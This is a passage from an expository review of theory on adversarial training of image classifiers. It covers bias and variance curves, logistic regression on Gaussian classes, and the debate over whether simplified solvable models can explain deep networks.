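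The variance should stop rising in two dimensions too if the range of budgets is wide enough. At a budget of 2, the adversary can move any input to any point of the square, so the best network has the same output everywhere. But the peak would still be at too large a budget. With 20 random inputs, squares of opposite classes typically begin to overlap at a budget of about 0.2, and the variance was still rising at 0.5.

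#### Logistic regression on Gaussian classes

The Gaussian test used a mean vector $\theta$ of length 1, noise with $\sigma=0.7$, and an exact $\ell_2$ attack. Yu and colleagues found that the bias fell slightly at small budgets before rising. They attribute this to the simplicity of the problem, in which the best classifier is already linear, so a small budget does not lead to a qualitatively wrong boundary, although it could for a deep network on images.

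For logistic regression, the average model in the decomposition of the logistic loss is the linear classifier with the average weights $\mathbb E[\hat w]$. The Gaussian noise and the $\ell_2$ attack are the same in every direction, so $\mathbb E[\hat w]$ points along $\theta$, the best direction, at every useful budget. The bias therefore depends only on the length of the average weights, which sets how confident the average model is. The bias is lowest when this length is $2/\sigma^2$, or about 4.1. Changing the budget can move the length towards this value or away from it. At large budgets the weights shrink towards zero, and the bias rises to $\log2$.

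Confidence can also account for the variance peak. Below the threshold, some linear classifier has a positive worst-case margin on every training example. Let $\kappa$ be the largest margin that weights of length 1 can achieve without an attack. Scaling those weights to length $s$ gives a worst-case margin of $s(\kappa-\varepsilon)$, so reaching a given small training loss requires

$$s\;\propto\;\frac1{\kappa-\varepsilon}.$$

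For the settings of Yu and colleagues, the high-dimensional theory gives $\kappa\approx0.71$, so the weights need to be about six times as long at $\varepsilon=0.6$ as without an attack. With longer weights, the same differences in direction produce larger differences in predicted log-odds. Above the threshold, the best weights have a finite length, which shrinks as the attack budget grows. The variance should therefore peak near the threshold, although the height of the peak depends on the length of training.

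This model passes the test almost completely, but it does not reproduce the rise in standard error with budget that Yu and colleagues found in their CIFAR-10 networks. For Gaussian classes under an $\ell_2$ attack, a larger budget leaves standard accuracy unchanged below the threshold and raises it above the threshold (see the earlier section on exact linear results). A simplified model and a network can therefore have bias and variance curves of nearly the same shape even when adversarial training has opposite effects on their standard accuracy.

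### Attacked inputs and later measurements

The four properties concern unperturbed test images, while adversarial training aims to lower the risk on attacked ones. Yu and colleagues also measured bias and variance on attacked CIFAR-10 images, using the worst perturbation for each network. As they strengthened the test attack, the bias went from rising with the training budget to falling with it, and the variance went from having a single peak to falling steadily. The bias remained much larger than the variance. A simplified model of robust risk therefore has to reproduce different curves from those in the table above.

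The properties also depend on the test images. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by blur, noise and similar effects, the bias fell and then rose, and the variance had two dips. Small training budgets lowered both.

Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, partly replicates these findings. Liu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 1 to 20. With the usual cross-entropy loss, bias on unperturbed images again rose steadily with the budget, and variance had a single peak. With a rescaled squared loss, which pulls the network's output for the correct class towards a fixed number, bias hardly changed with the budget, and variance was always very low.

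Liu takes the low variance as a sign of more stable training, but it may partly reflect the lower confidence that Liu also reports for this training recipe. Moving two networks' predicted probabilities halfway towards equal probabilities for all classes reduces the squared distance between their predictions to a quarter, without changing the predicted class of any image. In another experiment, with a different learning-rate schedule and data augmentation, Liu found that variance was the larger part of the risk on unperturbed images, which contradicts the fourth property.

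There is reasonably good evidence that the variance rises and then falls in cross-entropy training, but this does not happen in all adversarial training. No one appears to have published a replication of the comparison between networks and simplified models.

Bias and variance can also help explain why a remedy works. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Yu and colleagues found that extra unlabelled images lowered both bias and variance, while starting from an adversarially pretrained network mainly lowered bias. Beyond a certain width, making networks wider lowered bias only a little more. These results fit the regression example, in which a shortage of data caused a large bias.

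### The case for solvable models

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) defend simplified models in general in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not lack of access, because researchers can measure every weight and gradient of a network. Physicists learned much about complicated systems from solvable ones such as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. Simon and colleagues expect solvable learning problems to help in the same way, by suggesting which phenomena and mechanisms to look for in real networks.

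One example is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row. Its output is linear in the input, but its training is not linear in the weights. For suitable data and starting weights, one can solve exactly for how the weights change during training. The network learns stronger correlations between inputs and outputs before weaker ones. Similarly, nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

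The quadratic approximation in the section on overfitting also gives a testable limit on the curvature of the training loss, above which the steps overshoot. For gradient descent without momentum, that limit is $2/a$, where $a$ is the learning rate. In experiments that Simon and colleagues review, the largest curvature of the loss for networks trained on CIFAR-10 rose during training and then stayed near $2/a$, for several architectures and learning rates. The quadratic approximation predicts where the curvature stops rising, but explaining why training continues there without diverging requires third derivatives of the loss.

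Theory has also helped practitioners choose learning rates. An analysis of very wide networks led to a way of scaling the starting weights and learning rates with width. With this scaling, the best learning rate for a small language model is nearly the best for a much wider one, so developers can tune it on the small model, which takes less compute.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that linear models learn no features. This also applies to linearised networks, which replace a network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights. These can represent complicated functions, but their internal features stay fixed during training. Simon and colleagues accept that such models often overestimate how much data a network needs, and that they avoid the difficulties of nonconvex training.

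Simon and colleagues reply that solvable nonlinear models now exist. For example, if the inputs are Gaussian and the label depends on only a few directions, a network can provably find those directions and learn from fewer examples than a method with fixed features. In adversarial training, Li and Li's patch model and Zhang and colleagues' vision-transformer model are also nonlinear. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each nonlinear model covers only part of what networks do and that no common framework has emerged.

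A linear model can also be informative because it does not learn features. Logistic regression has a variance peak at the robust interpolation threshold, so such a peak does not require feature learning. Feature learning may still contribute to the peak in deep networks.

A harder problem is that many models fit the same qualitative fact. For example, the test loss of large networks falls as a power of the amount of data, and researchers have variously explained this by the dimension of the data, the way networks store features and the structure of tasks. Simon and colleagues propose that the decisive test is to predict the exponent from measurements of the data, architecture and optimiser. No theory does this reliably across realistic settings.

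*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a prediction is valuable for a similar reason, because a single number would depend on the data, the architecture and the training together. It also recommends checking a hypothesis in extreme cases, where the right answer is easier to know, and discarding it if it fails. This test is useful only if the extreme cases are relevant. For adversarial training, the case of unlimited data may be a poor guide to a network with a large robust generalisation gap.

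Yu and colleagues offer a different remedy, measuring two curves instead of one. This ruled out some models, but the Gaussian example shows that two curves can still leave a basic disagreement undetected. Adding the standard error as a third curve would have revealed it.

Critics also object that theorists often choose a model after they know the fact it is meant to explain. *Quick paper review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues on the same forum, argues that the field has mostly "retrodicted" known phenomena. The reviewer accepts the scaling of learning rates as an exception, but thinks that experiments or simple heuristic models could also have produced it.

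Simon and colleagues answer doubts about usefulness by arguing that theories of single components, such as optimisers and learning-rate rules, can help before anyone has a theory of a whole language model. A commenter on the review suggests that the weak connection to large models shows the need for a theory of data, but the reviewer doubts that such a theory would be more useful. However, the reviewer says that small models of how networks pack many features into few dimensions led to techniques that at least one leading AI company uses, and is not opposed to simplified models as such.

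The objection is weaker against the tests of Yu and colleagues. The box picture, the Gaussian classes and the model with one reliable feature all predate these bias and variance measurements, so nobody could have designed them to fit the curves. Yu and colleagues did choose the dimensions and sample sizes, but the variance peak in logistic regression persisted when they varied $n=d$ from 10 to 500.

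### Four kinds of claim

How closely a simplified model must resemble a network depends on the claim it is used to support. A counterexample doesn't need to resemble a network at all, but its proof must be correct and it must satisfy the assumptions of the statement it refutes. For example, the three-input regression problem of Raghunathan and colleagues proves that adversarial training can raise standard error even when one predictor is best for both standard and robust error. This holds regardless of results on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show how often the effect occurs.

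A simplified model may also establish a possible mechanism by showing that certain ingredients are enough to produce an effect. The evidence is more convincing if removing one ingredient makes the effect disappear. To claim that the same mechanism operates in trained networks, one has to measure or alter the intermediate step in those networks. In the Gaussian model, for example, the variance peak comes largely from changes in confidence. One could test this explanation on image networks by rescaling their outputs to the same average confidence at every budget and recomputing the variance. If the peak remained, changes in average confidence could not be its main cause.

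Testing a claim about the direction of an effect requires comparing networks that differ in one factor, with the others held fixed. The claim also needs a stated range, because in several models from earlier sections adversarial training helps at one sample size or budget and hurts at another. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) includes such a test of its theoretical prediction that fitting the training data too closely harms robustness in regression. In an experiment with 300 training and 92 test observations, the standard risk of a neural network rose mildly at most as its training error fell, while its adversarial risk rose much more. The increase was smaller with more input variables. This result supports the predicted direction on one small dataset, but not a particular amount of harm, and it may not hold for image classifiers.

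The theory behind a new training method often has to predict only the direction of an effect. For the two methods examined earlier, Fair Robust Learning and Robust Alignment, predicting even the direction requires a theorem about the algorithm that the researchers actually run.

To predict the size of an effect, researchers have to measure the model's parameters without using the result they want to predict. The limit of $2/a$ on the curvature meets this requirement because the experimenter sets the learning rate $a$. The exact error curves for linear models meet it in simulations, where the researcher chooses $\theta$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$. For photographs, only $\varepsilon$ is known. A useful test would be to choose values of $\theta$ and $\sigma$ that reproduce a network's robust error at one sample size, then use the same values to predict the error at other sample sizes and perturbation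 budgets. Agreement at the first sample size would not be evidence for the model, since the values were chosen to produce it.
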